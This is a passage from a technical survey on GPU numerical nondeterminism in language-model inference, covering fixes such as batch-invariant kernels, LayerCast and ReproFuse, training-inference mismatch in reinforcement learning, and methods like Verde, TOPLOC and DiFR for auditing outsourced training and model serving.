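They also explain why higher precision alone can't reduce this to zero. When the two leading scores are close, the chance that their gap is smaller than x is roughly proportional to x. In their data, it was between 0.06x and 0.17x. Suppose it is 0.1x, and that changing the GPU shifts the gap by a typical amount Δ. Half of such shifts go in the direction that can reverse the order, so the chance of a changed token is about 0.05Δ. Over L tokens, the chance of a different answer is

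1 − (1 − 0.05Δ)ᴸ.

The median shift was 0.063 in BF16 and about 0.00002 between two of the GPUs with LayerCast. For a 300-token answer, the formula gives 61% and 0.03%, respectively. Reducing the rounding error tenfold makes changed tokens ten times as rare, but they never disappear entirely.

LayerCast is slow because generating each token requires reading all the weights from memory, and the converted copies are twice as large. Chu and colleagues found that it took 133% to 374% longer than ordinary inference on an A6000 GPU. This was a bigger slowdown than that of any other method they timed on the same models, except possibly the batch-invariant kernels.

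ReproFuse, built by Cooper and colleagues, converts the weights inside the multiplication kernel, so the GPU only has to read the 16-bit versions. It ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast. It also fixes the order of every sum based only on the matrix dimensions, and uses ordinary IEEE-standard FP32 multiply-add instructions instead of the GPU's special matrix circuits.

In tests on the A100, L40S and H100, the matrix multiplications matched bit for bit. They were also batch-invariant for up to 64 rows, but the result changed at 65 rows, where ReproFuse switches to another configuration. The guarantee did not cover attention. Across the 12 combinations, only one problem had a different answer, which the researchers traced to the attention kernel on the H100.

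Even with faster memory access, the kernel that provides these guarantees was slower than one that used the GPU's matrix circuits with less precise arithmetic. It took 2.4 times as long for typical generation shapes and 5.6 times as long for prompts. All the tests used a single GPU. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) addresses changes in the number of GPUs. Its kernels add numbers in one fixed tree that covers sums both within and between GPUs, so dividing a layer among more GPUs doesn't change how the numbers are grouped.

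### Training a model to have fewer near-ties

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tried changing the model instead of the software. During fine-tuning, they added a penalty whenever the two leading scores were too close. If z₁ and z₂ are those scores, the penalty is

max(0, m − (z₁ − z₂)),

where m is the desired margin. They set m to 2Q, where Q is larger than 99.9% of the measured changes in the gap. Their argument for doubling Q treats it as a change in a single score, although it already describes the gap between two. Even so, 2Q gave the best trade-off in their tests on several models.

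They fine-tuned a Qwen model with half a billion weights on school mathematics problems, with and without the penalty. When the model processed 32 prompts together instead of one at a time, 53.8% of answers changed without the penalty and 38.1% changed with it. Accuracy fell from 35.9% to 33.1% with the penalty.

The method makes near-ties rarer but can't eliminate them, and it doesn't change the rounding. The remaining changes occurred at the same typical gap as before, so a verifier like MarginGate would need about the same threshold. The benefit didn't extend to programming problems. More than a third of answers still varied, so the method is at most a supplement to others.

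### Choosing a method

The prices below come from different models and hardware, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Method | What stays the same | What may change | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch-invariant modes | Every bit | Other requests and their number | 1.4 to 10 times the latency |
| Detent | Every bit | Other requests, their number and cached text | 4% to 17% more latency, plus tuning |
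| CoRun | The text | Other requests, their number and order of arrival | About 70% more time per step in one test |
| BlockLock | Every bit | Content and length of other requests | Under 1% more latency than PyTorch batching |
| LLM-42 | The text of selected requests | Other requests and their number | 48% to 72% more time if every request needs it |
| MarginGate | The text, in calibration tests | Other requests and their number | 9% to 85% more time |
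| LayerCast | The text, nearly always | Batch size and GPU type | 133% to 374% more time |
| ReproFuse | Every bit of the matrix multiplications | Batch size up to 64 and GPU type | Less than LayerCast |
| Margin fine-tuning | Nothing guaranteed | Batch size | Up to 2.9 points of accuracy |

For someone who controls the server and uses one type of GPU, the built-in modes of vLLM and SGLang are the simplest place to start. If they are too slow, Detent has the best measured combination of speed and guaranteed repeatability, but an engineer has to describe the kernel selection in Detent's language. Most of these methods don't keep results the same when the GPU, software version or number format changes.

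### The case against one fixed answer

*Stochastic CHAOS* argues that deterministic inference shouldn't be the default goal. A language model defines a probability distribution over answers, and a single answer shows little of it. A model may solve a problem in most samples but fail in its greedy answer, or give a harmful answer so rarely that one run misses it. Some reasoning methods also generate several solutions and take a vote, which is pointless if all the solutions are the same. The paper adds that a prompt that defeats a deterministic model's safety training will work every time it is used.

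These are good reasons not to judge a model by one greedy answer, but they don't justify leaving rounding noise in. The paper distinguishes deliberate sampling from numerical nondeterminism, and a server can keep the sampling while removing the nondeterminism. Rounding noise is also a poor way to explore the range of answers a model can give. In the test with 1,000 identical requests, every answer began with the same 102 tokens, and the later differences depended on how the server had grouped its work.

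Seeded sampling gives varied answers that can still be repeated. Gond and colleagues describe how SGLang does this. For each possible token i with score zᵢ, it uses the seed to compute a number uᵢ between 0 and 1, then picks the token with the largest value of

zᵢ − ln(−ln uᵢ).

This selects each token with the same probability as ordinary sampling at temperature 1. A researcher can generate 100 answers with 100 seeds to study the distribution, and later recreate any one of them. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* recommends using different seeds to do this. The deterministic mode defaults to seed 42, so a user who never sets a seed gets the same answer to a prompt every time, which *Stochastic CHAOS* warns about.

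Setting a seed doesn't guarantee repeatable answers. SGLang accepts a seed without its deterministic mode, but the scores can still change with the batch. Even in deterministic mode, Xin and colleagues found that seeded answers changed in all 20 tests in which another request in the batch used greedy decoding or limited sampling to the most probable tokens. The answers stayed the same when every request used plain temperature sampling, so it is worth testing seeds alongside requests with other sampling settings.

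*Stochastic CHAOS* proposes two weaker goals that are enough for many uses. Distributional reproducibility means that different answers keep appearing with the same frequencies, and semantic stability means that the answers keep the same meaning. A chat service may need only these, while a developer looking for the cause of one wrong answer needs to reproduce that exact answer.

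## Keeping sampling and training consistent in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning (RL), a language model learns from its own answers. At each step, the model writes several answers to a prompt, a program scores them (for example, by checking the result of a mathematics problem), and the optimizer makes the tokens of the better answers more probable. This process needs the probability of every token twice, to pick the token during sampling and to compute the gradient during training.

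In the Breakout experiments, rounding noise mattered because it eventually changed an action. Language model RL has a further problem, called the training-inference mismatch. One program usually samples the text and another trains the model, and the two compute slightly different probabilities for the same tokens.

### Two engines with the same weights

A model generates an answer one token at a time, while the gradient step processes whole answers at once and needs a backward pass. Engineers therefore generate answers with an inference engine such as vLLM and compute gradients with a training engine such as Megatron-LM or PyTorch's FSDP. Both engines load the same weights, but they use different kernels, batch sizes and numbers of GPUs, so they group the terms in their sums differently and round at different points.

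*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) shows the mismatch in one sentence from Qwen3-8B. After "The problem states", the inference engine gave "that" the highest probability, while the training engine gave a probability of 56% to a colon followed by a line break. The two engines give most tokens nearly the same probability, but in RL with a smaller Qwen model, their probabilities for the worst tokens in a batch differed by a factor of almost 2.7. Mixture-of-experts models are more vulnerable because a small difference can send a token to different experts.

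Training is on-policy if the answers come from the same probability distribution that the optimizer is updating, and off-policy otherwise. The importance ratio measures the discrepancy for each token:

k = p / q,

where p is the training engine's probability for the token and q is the inference engine's. On-policy training requires k = 1 for every token.

Many RL algorithms also use a second ratio, a token's probability after an update divided by its probability before, and clip it to keep updates small. Clipping usually doesn't correct the mismatch, because both probabilities come from the training engine and the ratio starts at exactly 1 however much the inference engine's probability differs.

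### How small differences compound

The ratio for a whole answer is the product of its token ratios. If every token's ratio is 1.001, an answer of 4,096 tokens has a ratio of 1.001⁴⁰⁹⁶, or about 60. If the differences are the same size but random in direction, they mostly cancel, and the answer's ratio typically differs from 1 by about 0.1% × √4096, or 6.4%.

Real differences don't cancel completely. The inference engine picks a token more often when it gives that token a higher probability than the training engine does, so q tends to be larger than p for the tokens in an answer. The average of ln(q/p) over these tokens is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero only if the two engines assign the same probabilities. With a divergence of 0.001 per token, ln k averages −4.1 over 4,096 tokens, so a typical answer is about 60 times less probable in the training engine than in the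 inference engine. The average ratio over all possible answers must still be 1, so a few rare answers have very large ratios.

In *Different Parallelism, Same Bits*, Zhu, Xin and colleagues (2026) measured this one-sided part of the mismatch in a 30-billion-weight mixture-of-experts model. This part was 7% to 10% of the average difference during normal training and 51% when training began to collapse. On single tokens, the mismatch was typically 65% to 96% as large as the change in log-probability from one optimizer step, when comparing tokens about which the model was equally uncertain.

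### What happens when the engines agree exactly

Thinking Machines trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems in three ways, with answers of up to 4,096 tokens. In the first run, which had no correction for differences between the sampling and training engines, the reward collapsed partway through, and both the loss and the KL divergence spiked around step 318. The second run weighted the updates by the importance ratio and trained smoothly, although the divergence stayed around 0.001 with occasional spikes. In the third run, the two engines produced bitwise identical results, so the divergence was zero throughout and training was smooth without a correction. Batch-invariant kernels made this possible, since a training engine can't consistently match an inference engine whose results vary for the same input.

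This experiment shows that exact agreement can work, but the weighted run avoided collapse too. The VeXact experiments give stronger evidence that the mismatch causes collapse. VeXact is an inference engine that shares its kernels with the training engine. A 30-billion-parameter model's score on AIME problems fell from 0.293 to 0.067 after step 280 with ordinary vLLM, but reached 0.534 with VeXact. VeXact also kept a smaller model's training stable with three seeds.

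One reason for the damage is that an update calculated for one engine may not have the intended effect in the other. During the first ten steps of a run with vLLM, 17.3% of token probabilities moved in the wrong direction, for example falling when the token came from a better-than-average answer. No token probabilities moved in the wrong direction with VeXact.

### Correcting the ratio

Let k be the probability the training engine assigns to a sampled token, divided by the probability the inference engine assigned to it. Multiplying each token's gradient by k compensates for the inference engine picking that token too often or too rarely. But if k is very large for a few tokens, they dominate the update. Truncated importance sampling limits this by replacing k with min(k, C), where C is a fixed cap. Masking instead discards tokens whose k is too far from 1.

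A token-level weight corrects for the difference between the sampler and the trainer in the probability of each token, but not in the probability of the text before it. Weighting by the ratio of the two probabilities of the whole answer corrects for both, but these ratios vary so much that learning becomes slow.

Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, explain why a fixed cap mainly affects uncertain tokens. They rewrite the ratio as

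k = p + (1 − p) × e^ε,

where ε is the difference between the two engines' log-odds for the token. If e^ε is 3, a token with p = 50% has a ratio of 2, while one with p = 99% has a ratio of only 1.02. The size of ε hardly depends on p, so Yu and colleagues cap e^ε instead, which amounts to capping k at 1 + λ(1 − p) for a chosen λ. Across five mathematics benchmarks, this gave the best average score of the methods they compared on each of three mixture-of-experts models.

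Corrections also leave the "deployment gap" described in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The optimizer improves the model as the training engine computes it, but users receive answers from the inference engine. The corrections tested in the paper also need an extra forward pass, which adds about 25% to the computation needed for training.

### Using FP16 in both engines

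Qi and colleagues instead propose changing the number format from BF16 to FP16, whose rounding steps are eight times smaller. Over whole answers, where errors accumulate, they found that the mismatch between sampling and training was about 24 times smaller with FP16.

The test of this change used 1,460 mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-weight model could already solve in 20% to 80% of attempts. A sound algorithm should eventually train the model to solve nearly all of them. The two figures in the first two rows come from two RL software packages.

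| Method | Format | Highest training accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, a common RL algorithm, without correction | BF16 | 73% and 84% | Collapsed |
| GRPO with truncated token ratios | BF16 | 82% and 88% | Collapsed |
| GRPO with masking by whole-answer ratio | BF16 | 95% | Stable but slow |
| Basic policy gradient with importance weights | FP16 | 99% | Stable |

FP16 also helped with a 14-billion-weight model and a 30-billion-weight mixture-of-experts model. Qi and colleagues call BF16's low precision the root cause of the mismatch, but FP16 only shrinks the differences, because the engines still group their sums differently. Some models also overflow in FP16, as Gemma-3-4B did in the probe experiments, and Qi and colleagues acknowledge that this could be a problem for very large models.

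Raising the precision of only one engine can help or hurt training. Qi and colleagues stabilised BF16 training by running inference in FP32, but inference then took nearly three times as long. In *Defeating the trainer-generator precision mismatch in TRL* (Dirhoussi, Gallouédec and colleagues, 2026), training failed at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ when the training engine computed in FP32 and vLLM in BF16. It succeeded when both computed in FP32, or when the training engine kept its weights in FP32 but did its matrix multiplications in BF16 like vLLM. Training failed at that learning rate when the training engine also stored its weights in BF16, even though the formats matched, probably because rounding erased many of the small updates.

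### Matching different numbers of GPUs

The inference engine often splits each layer across several GPUs, while the training engine may not split it at all. Batch-invariant kernels don't remove this difference. Some layers divide their outputs among the GPUs, so each GPU computes complete sums and the number of GPUs doesn't matter. Others divide the inputs, so each GPU computes only part of every sum, and the result can depend on the number of GPUs.

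For eight terms, an ordinary kernel on one GPU might add from a to h in order. On two GPUs, it would add a to d on one and e to h on the other, then combine the totals. The kernels that Zhang and colleagues built always compute

((a + b) + (c + d)) + ((e + f) + (g + h)).

One GPU can do all of this, two can take half each, or four can take one pair each, and the grouping never changes.

Zhang and colleagues generated answers to AIME problems with fixed seeds under 12 combinations of batch size and GPU count. Qwen3-8B gave an average of 12 different answers per problem with ordinary kernels, 7.87 with batch-invariant kernels alone, and one with both batch-invariant kernels and the tree reduction. Using both took 22% to 63% longer than ordinary inference.

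They then trained a 1.7-billion-weight model on school mathematics, using four GPUs per layer for inference and one for training. The share of problems it solved at the first attempt reached 0.60 with ordinary kernels, 0.68 with batch-invariant ones and 0.73 with zero divergence. Differences this large between runs of a small model could be partly due to chance.

### Bitwise-consistent pairs of engines

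Sampling and training match completely only if every operation in the forward pass gives the same result in both. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* describes how developers achieved this with TorchTitan, PyTorch's training engine for large models. They checked every kernel call, imported vLLM's forward kernels into TorchTitan and wrote backward passes for them. Each engine still had its own copy of the model's code, so a small edit to one could break the match. PyTorch's *torch.compile for TorchTitan RL* (2026) describes a later version in which both engines use a single definition of the model.

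*IsoExec* (Jiang, 2026) connects vLLM with Megatron instead. A shared specification lists every choice that can affect rounding, and the software uses hashes to check that both engines follow the same specification.

Most such systems force both engines to add numbers in one agreed order. Zhu and colleagues found that this can reduce training throughput by up to 91%. Their system, Unimatch, lets each engine use its own configuration. Where possible, it divides the work so that each GPU computes complete sums. Elsewhere, it converts partial results to integers before adding them. For example, multiplying 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0 by 10,000 gives 16, 27 and 10,000, which add up to 10,043 in any order.

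| Engines | Model | Time compared with ordinary engines | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM and TorchTitan | Qwen3 1.7B | 2.4 times | Higher reward over 100 steps |
| vLLM and Megatron with IsoExec | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 1.25 times | No meaningful gain over 50 steps |
| vLLM and Megatron with Unimatch | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.98 to 1.04 times | Kept improving for 300 steps, while ordinary engines collapsed |

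Unimatch's timings also include tests on a second model. The results for IsoExec and Unimatch don't necessarily conflict, because 50 steps may be too few to reveal a collapse. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, accuracy on AIME problems with the ordinary engines peaked near step 220, then fell from 34.3% to 2.2%. Truncated importance sampling didn't prevent the collapse.

A training run may not be repeatable even when the sampling and training engines give the same results, because the backward pass may still use atomic adds. To make training repeatable, LMSYS combined SGLang's deterministic mode with the RL package slime, and two separate runs on Qwen3-8B produced identical curves.

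### Whether a small mismatch is harmless

Ke, Cai and Wang (2026) provide the best evidence that exact agreement between the sampling and training engines isn't always necessary, in *Where Rounding Happens Matters*. They found that training was stable when both engines compiled the model or neither did, but collapsed when only one did. Compilation merges several operations into one kernel, which can keep intermediate results in FP32, whereas separate kernels round each result to BF16 before passing it on.

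Ke and colleagues therefore changed where the training engine rounds, without changing its matrix multiplication or attention kernels. They tested four Qwen-family models with up to 8 billion weights, and ordinary BF16 training collapsed in all of them. To keep training stable, it was enough to match the sampling engine's rounding in the calculation that gives attention information about token positions, including any normalisation just before it. A control with zero mismatch also remained stable. The rounding change added only 0.9% to 2% to the training engine's computing time.

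It also removed surprisingly little of the mismatch. In the three models Ke and colleagues measured at fixed weights, the KL divergence fell by 22%, 9% and 3%. The kind of error may therefore matter more than its average size. The values at the affected points weren't evenly spread between neighbouring BF16 numbers, so their rounding errors may be more systematic than random noise. However, Ke and colleagues don't show that this causes the collapse.

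No single divergence value separates stable runs from those that collapse. Thinking Machines' weighted run was stable at about 0.001, while the uncorrected models that Ke and colleagues measured started between 0.0004 and 0.0007 and later collapsed. Fireworks AI's *frontier lab training infrastructure as a service* reports a collapse around step 20 with a divergence of about 0.013, even though the algorithm discarded about 45% of the tokens. Fireworks sells matched engines, so this example may not be typical.

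Correcting for the mismatch can also be enough. In the VeXact experiments, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained almost as well as with zero mismatch when the researchers truncated the token ratios and also rejected answers with a large total mismatch. Truncating token ratios alone had failed in experiments by Qi and colleagues and by Zhu and colleagues. Without a zero-mismatch run for comparison, it is hard to know whether the truncation and rejection thresholds are right.

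Many large RL systems are off-policy even when their sampling and training engines match exactly, because they generate answers with slightly old weights while training continues. Matching the engines lets engineers study the effect of the old weights separately. When running exactly matched engines all the time is impractical, a reasonable approach is to record both engines' probabilities for every token and switch to matched engines when a run becomes unstable. If the instability remains with zero mismatch, the cause lies elsewhere, perhaps in the reward or the learning rate.

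## Checking someone else's training run or model output by repeating it

A company that pays someone else to train a model can't easily tell whether the trainer used the agreed data or stopped early. Someone who uses an open model through a hosting service can't see whether the provider has compressed the model's weights to save money. A regulator may want evidence that a data centre did the training it declared and nothing else. In each case, an auditor can ask for a record of the computation and repeat part of it.

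Alternatively, the provider can supply a cryptographic proof that the computation was correct. According to *Verde*, producing this proof takes at least 10,000 times as much work as the computation itself. Repeating the computation takes far less work, but repeating all of it would cancel the benefit of outsourcing, as *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) points out. Auditors therefore usually check a sample.

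Nondeterminism makes the result of such a check hard to interpret. *Hawkeye* (2026), which concerns repeating GPU work on a CPU, notes that even a correct computation may not match bit for bit. The auditor can either require identical bits, in which case both sides must first remove the nondeterminism, or allow differences up to some tolerance. With a tolerance, the auditor may reject an honest run (a false alarm) or accept a dishonest run whose results fall within the tolerance (a miss).

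### Comparing checkpoints within a tolerance

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed checking a training run by repeating intervals of it. The trainer saves a checkpoint every k steps and records the settings and data used at each step. To check an interval, the auditor loads the checkpoint at its start, repeats the k steps on the same data, and measures the distance between the resulting weights and the trainer's next checkpoint. The interval passes if that distance is at most a tolerance δ.

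The tolerance δ has to be larger than the error of an honest rerun but smaller than the distance between two independently trained networks. Jia and colleagues measured the rerun error as a fraction of that distance, using a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10. Repeating a single step gave 0.001. Repeating all 78,000 steps gave 0.955, so an honest rerun ended up almost as far from the original as an independently trained network. The auditor therefore has to check short intervals. One checkpoint per epoch, which many programs save anyway, was enough to keep the fraction well below 1.

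Jia and colleagues' conclusion that nobody can reproduce a whole run exactly doesn't apply to fully deterministic training, because it assumes that the hardware adds random noise at every step. In their test, PyTorch's deterministic operations reduced the error of a full rerun only to 0.569 and didn't help a 50-layer network, probably because another source of nondeterminism remained. *ReplayAudit* (2026) reports that, in outsourced fine-tuning of models with 7 to 14 billion weights, all 2,100 steps it tested matched bit for bit when repeated. Deterministic arithmetic made each step take about 9% to 13% longer.

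The tolerance is the weak point of proof of learning. The distance reduces millions of weights to one number, and *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) notes that several different checkpoints may fall below the threshold. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) cite later studies showing that such proofs can be forged because the test has to allow for noise. A proof that passes is therefore weaker evidence than Jia and colleagues believed.

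### Making different GPUs round the same way

Srivastava and colleagues remove the need for a tolerance, even if the trainer and the auditor have different GPUs. Both compute each layer in 64-bit precision and then round the result to 32 bits. Differences between GPUs first appear in the least significant bits, so rounding usually erases them.

Rounding fails when the two results lie on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. For example, if both parties round to whole numbers and the trainer gets 2.4999 while the auditor gets 2.5001, the trainer rounds to 2 and the auditor to 3. To prevent this, the trainer records that it rounded down, and the auditor rounds down too.

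The trainer records a rounding direction only for values far enough from the number they round to, and marks the rest as "ignore", because copying every direction would cause errors. For example, if the trainer gets 1.9999 and the auditor gets 2.0001, both should round to 2. If the auditor copied the trainer's "up", it would round 2.0001 to 3.

With this method, three types of NVIDIA GPU produced identical weights, both when training a 50-layer image network from scratch and when fine-tuning a small GPT-2. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, and auditing 1.3 to 1.7 times. The main drawback is the size of the log, which was 96 MB per step for the image network and 20 MB for GPT-2 after compression. The image network's log comes to about 7.5 terabytes over its 100 epochs of training. The auditor needed almost none of it, correcting at most about 25 values per step.

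If repeating a run correctly always gives identical weights, it is also easy to find where two runs diverged. Each party hashes its checkpoints, then hashes the hashes in pairs until a single hash remains, forming a tree. If the final hashes match, so do all the checkpoints. If they don't, the parties work back down the tree, each time choosing the half with the first mismatch. With 1,024 checkpoints, ten choices lead to the interval where the runs first differ, and a judge needs to repeat only that interval.

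This method requires an auditor whom the trainer trusts with the data and weights. It also assumes a known limit on how much GPUs' results can differ within one operation. The rounding log leaves the trainer a little freedom. Srivastava and colleagues consider it too small to change the model in a chosen way, but they call for more research.

### Narrowing a dispute to one operation

*Verde* replaces the trusted auditor with competing providers. The client gives the same job to two or more of them and accepts the result if they agree. If they disagree, a referee finds out who is wrong. The client can act as the referee, because the procedure leaves the referee very little to compute.

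The first stage finds the training step where the dispute began. Each provider sends hashes of, say, 20 checkpoints. The providers then repeat only the interval in which the hashes first differ, saving 20 checkpoints within it, and continue until the interval is a single step. Each provider repeats at most

1/20 + 1/20² + 1/20³ + … = 1/19

of the run, or about 5%. With 100 checkpoints it's about 1%, but for a model with 8 billion weights the storage grows from a few hundred gigabytes to a few terabytes.

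The second stage breaks that step into its operations, including those of the backward pass and the optimizer. The providers hash the inputs and outputs of each operation, and the referee looks for the first difference. If the providers disagree about which operation comes next or what its inputs are, the referee can settle the dispute from the model's definition and the earlier hashes, without running the operation. If they agree on the inputs but not the output, the referee has to run that one operation itself. This takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

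The client gets the correct result if at least one provider is honest. If all the providers return the same wrong result, there is no dispute and the client accepts it. The procedure also needs bitwise identical results across GPUs, because otherwise two honest providers could disagree. RepOps, the library that makes this possible, increased the training time of a billion-weight Llama model by 67% on an A100 and by 374% on the older T4. Paying two providers then at least doubles the total cost.

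*TAO* (2025) also narrows a dispute to one operation but allows a tolerance in that operation's result. Over a whole network, worst-case rounding errors add up to a limit too loose to be useful. For a single operation, the auditor can calculate a much tighter limit from the floating-point standard, or measure how much results vary between GPUs. Providers can keep their ordinary kernels, and the method added only about 0.3% to the response time of an 8-billion-weight Qwen model. But *Same Model, Different People* (2026) warns that tolerances of this kind leave decisions near a cut-off unsettled.

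### Spot checks and full coverage

Random checks are good at finding widespread errors but not rare ones. If a fraction f of the steps is wrong, n random checks miss all of them with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. If 1% of steps are wrong, 300 checks miss them all 5% of the time. If one step in 10,000 is wrong, the same 300 checks find it only 3% of the time.

Donaghy and colleagues therefore propose dividing the work among many auditors, who each repeat individual steps of OPEN-1B's training on an ordinary machine until together they have covered the whole run. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, instead reduce the work by combining quick fingerprints of the model's behaviour with occasional repeats. They tested this on language models with 100 million to 2 billion weights.

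### Checking which model processed a text

For language model inference, an auditor can require bit-identical output if both sides use the same batch-invariant software and the same type of GPU. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a commercial service that works this way, so checking whether two outputs are identical can settle any dispute. But hosting companies often use different GPUs and their own kernels, so other methods allow for numerical noise.

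In these methods, the auditor runs the prompt and the provider's finished answer through the model in one pass, which gives the model's calculation at every position. This is much faster than generating the answer again. Because the text is fixed, a different token choice at one position also can't change the text used to compare later positions.

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) compares activations from the model's last layer. Every 32 tokens, the provider records the 128 largest activations. Large activations are the most repeatable, because small ones often result from larger numbers cancelling each other. In one test, the exponent differed for 0.5% of the 128 largest activations, but for 8.5% of all 4,096. A compact encoding reduces the record to 258 bytes per 32 tokens, about a thousandth of the space needed for all the activations.

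An answer fails if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the remaining bits differ too much. Honest runs across several GPUs and attention kernels had at most 28 mismatched exponents. Runs had at least 67 when the provider had added a hidden instruction to the prompt, and at least 125 when it had used a different model. In these tests, TOPLOC never rejected an honest answer or accepted a dishonest one.

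The lack of false alarms is weaker evidence than the perfect record suggests, because Ong and colleagues chose the thresholds after seeing the honest results. A new GPU or kernel could produce more than 38 mismatches. Ong and colleagues also found only a small gap between 8-bit and BF16 inference, and they expect small changes to a prompt or to the weights to be hard to detect. A pass shows that the claimed model processed the text, but not that it chose the tokens.

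*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a reinforcement learning run that used TOPLOC to check answers generated by untrusted computers. The auditors could check answers up to 100 times faster than those computers generated them. They could also check only random batches, since a provider that doesn't know which batches will be checked has a reason to do all of them properly.

### Choosing a tolerance

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) also checks the choice of tokens. An auditor who knows the provider's sampling seed can work out which token the model should have picked at each position. At temperature zero, the auditor doesn't need a seed.

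The simplest test counts the tokens that differ. With Qwen3-8B, about 1% differed when the provider was honest, 3% when it stored attention keys and values in an 8-bit format, and 8% when it compressed the weights to four bits. The table shows the errors an auditor would make at these rates, assuming tokens differ independently.

| Tokens checked | Reject if at least this many differ | Honest provider rejected | 8-bit cache accepted | 4-bit weights accepted |
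|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 7.9% | 42% | 1.1% |
| 100 | 5 | 0.3% | 82% | 9.0% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 0.3% | 2.0% | Almost never |

With 100 tokens, raising the limit from 3 to 5 nearly eliminates false alarms but lets many more dishonest providers pass. Checking more tokens reduces both errors. An auditor who tests many providers needs a low false alarm rate, because even at 1% they would wrongly accuse about ten of every thousand honest ones.

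Checking more tokens helps only if dishonest providers differ from the auditor's calculation more often than honest ones do. For a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, about 5% of tokens differed when an honest provider used another software package, but only about 4% differed when a dishonest provider used the 8-bit cache. Any limit on differing tokens high enough to accept the honest provider would also accept the dishonest one.

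The auditor therefore has to decide which configurations count as honest. Karvonen and colleagues left that software package out of their main comparison for this model because its differences were so large. *Same Model, Different People* argues that the auditor or a common standard should set the list of accepted configurations, because a provider that sets its own list certifies only its own choice. *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (2026) also requires the parties to fix the measure and the threshold before the work starts.

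### How much text DiFR needs

Counting mismatches treats a near-tie the same as an obviously wrong token. DiFR's main measure instead uses the gap between the sampling scores of the token the auditor expected and the token the provider returned. The gap is zero if the tokens match, small if they nearly tied and large if the provider's token scored much lower. The auditor caps extreme gaps, averages over many tokens and compares the average with those from honest runs.

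The table shows how well this separated honest from altered runs of the mixture-of-experts model, with false alarms limited to 1%. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

| What the provider changed | 100 tokens | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling seed | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Weights compressed to 4 bits | 0.792 | 0.977 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
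| 8-bit cache for attention | 0.537 | 0.587 | 0.718 | 1.000 |
| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1 | 0.499 | 0.498 | 0.498 | 0.498 |

The paper's abstract gives a score above 0.999 for 4-bit weights with 300 tokens, but that figure covers all possible false alarm rates. The auditor needs closer to 1,000 tokens when false alarms are limited to 1%. The auditor missed the small temperature change because the honest runs came from different types of GPU and varied too much. When the auditor used the same hardware and software as the provider, it could detect the change with a few thousand tokens.

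The provider's only extra work is sharing the seed and the sampling method. The auditor needs the model's weights, so outsiders can't use DiFR on closed models. A second version, Activation-DiFR, compares compressed activations instead. It detected 4-bit weights from just two tokens and sent 25% to 75% less data than TOPLOC, but like TOPLOC it doesn't check how the provider chose the tokens.

Karvonen and colleagues also tested five companies that served Llama 3.1 8B, using about 500,000 tokens from each at temperature zero. Groq's results were close to BF16 and SiliconFlow's were close to 8-bit weights, as each company had advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more. An older prompt template probably caused at least part of the difference for Cerebras and DeepInfra, so a high score shows that a provider's setup is different but doesn't establish that it is worse. Tests at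 temperature zero also provide little evidence about how a provider handles requests at other temperatures.

### Checks by regulators

Governments might use the same methods to verify an international agreement on AI. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) sets out two requirements. Repeating random parts of a declared computation has to give the declared results, and producing a matching declaration without having run the computation has to be infeasible. A successful check covers only the declared work, so to rule out undeclared training, the regulator also has to account for the rest of the data centre's computing time.

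Repeating the work also means giving someone access to the code, data and weights. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests doing this in a data centre that both sides trust, which would report only whether the results matched. Keeping everything else secret could be difficult, and a government might guard this information as closely as the location of its nuclear weapons.
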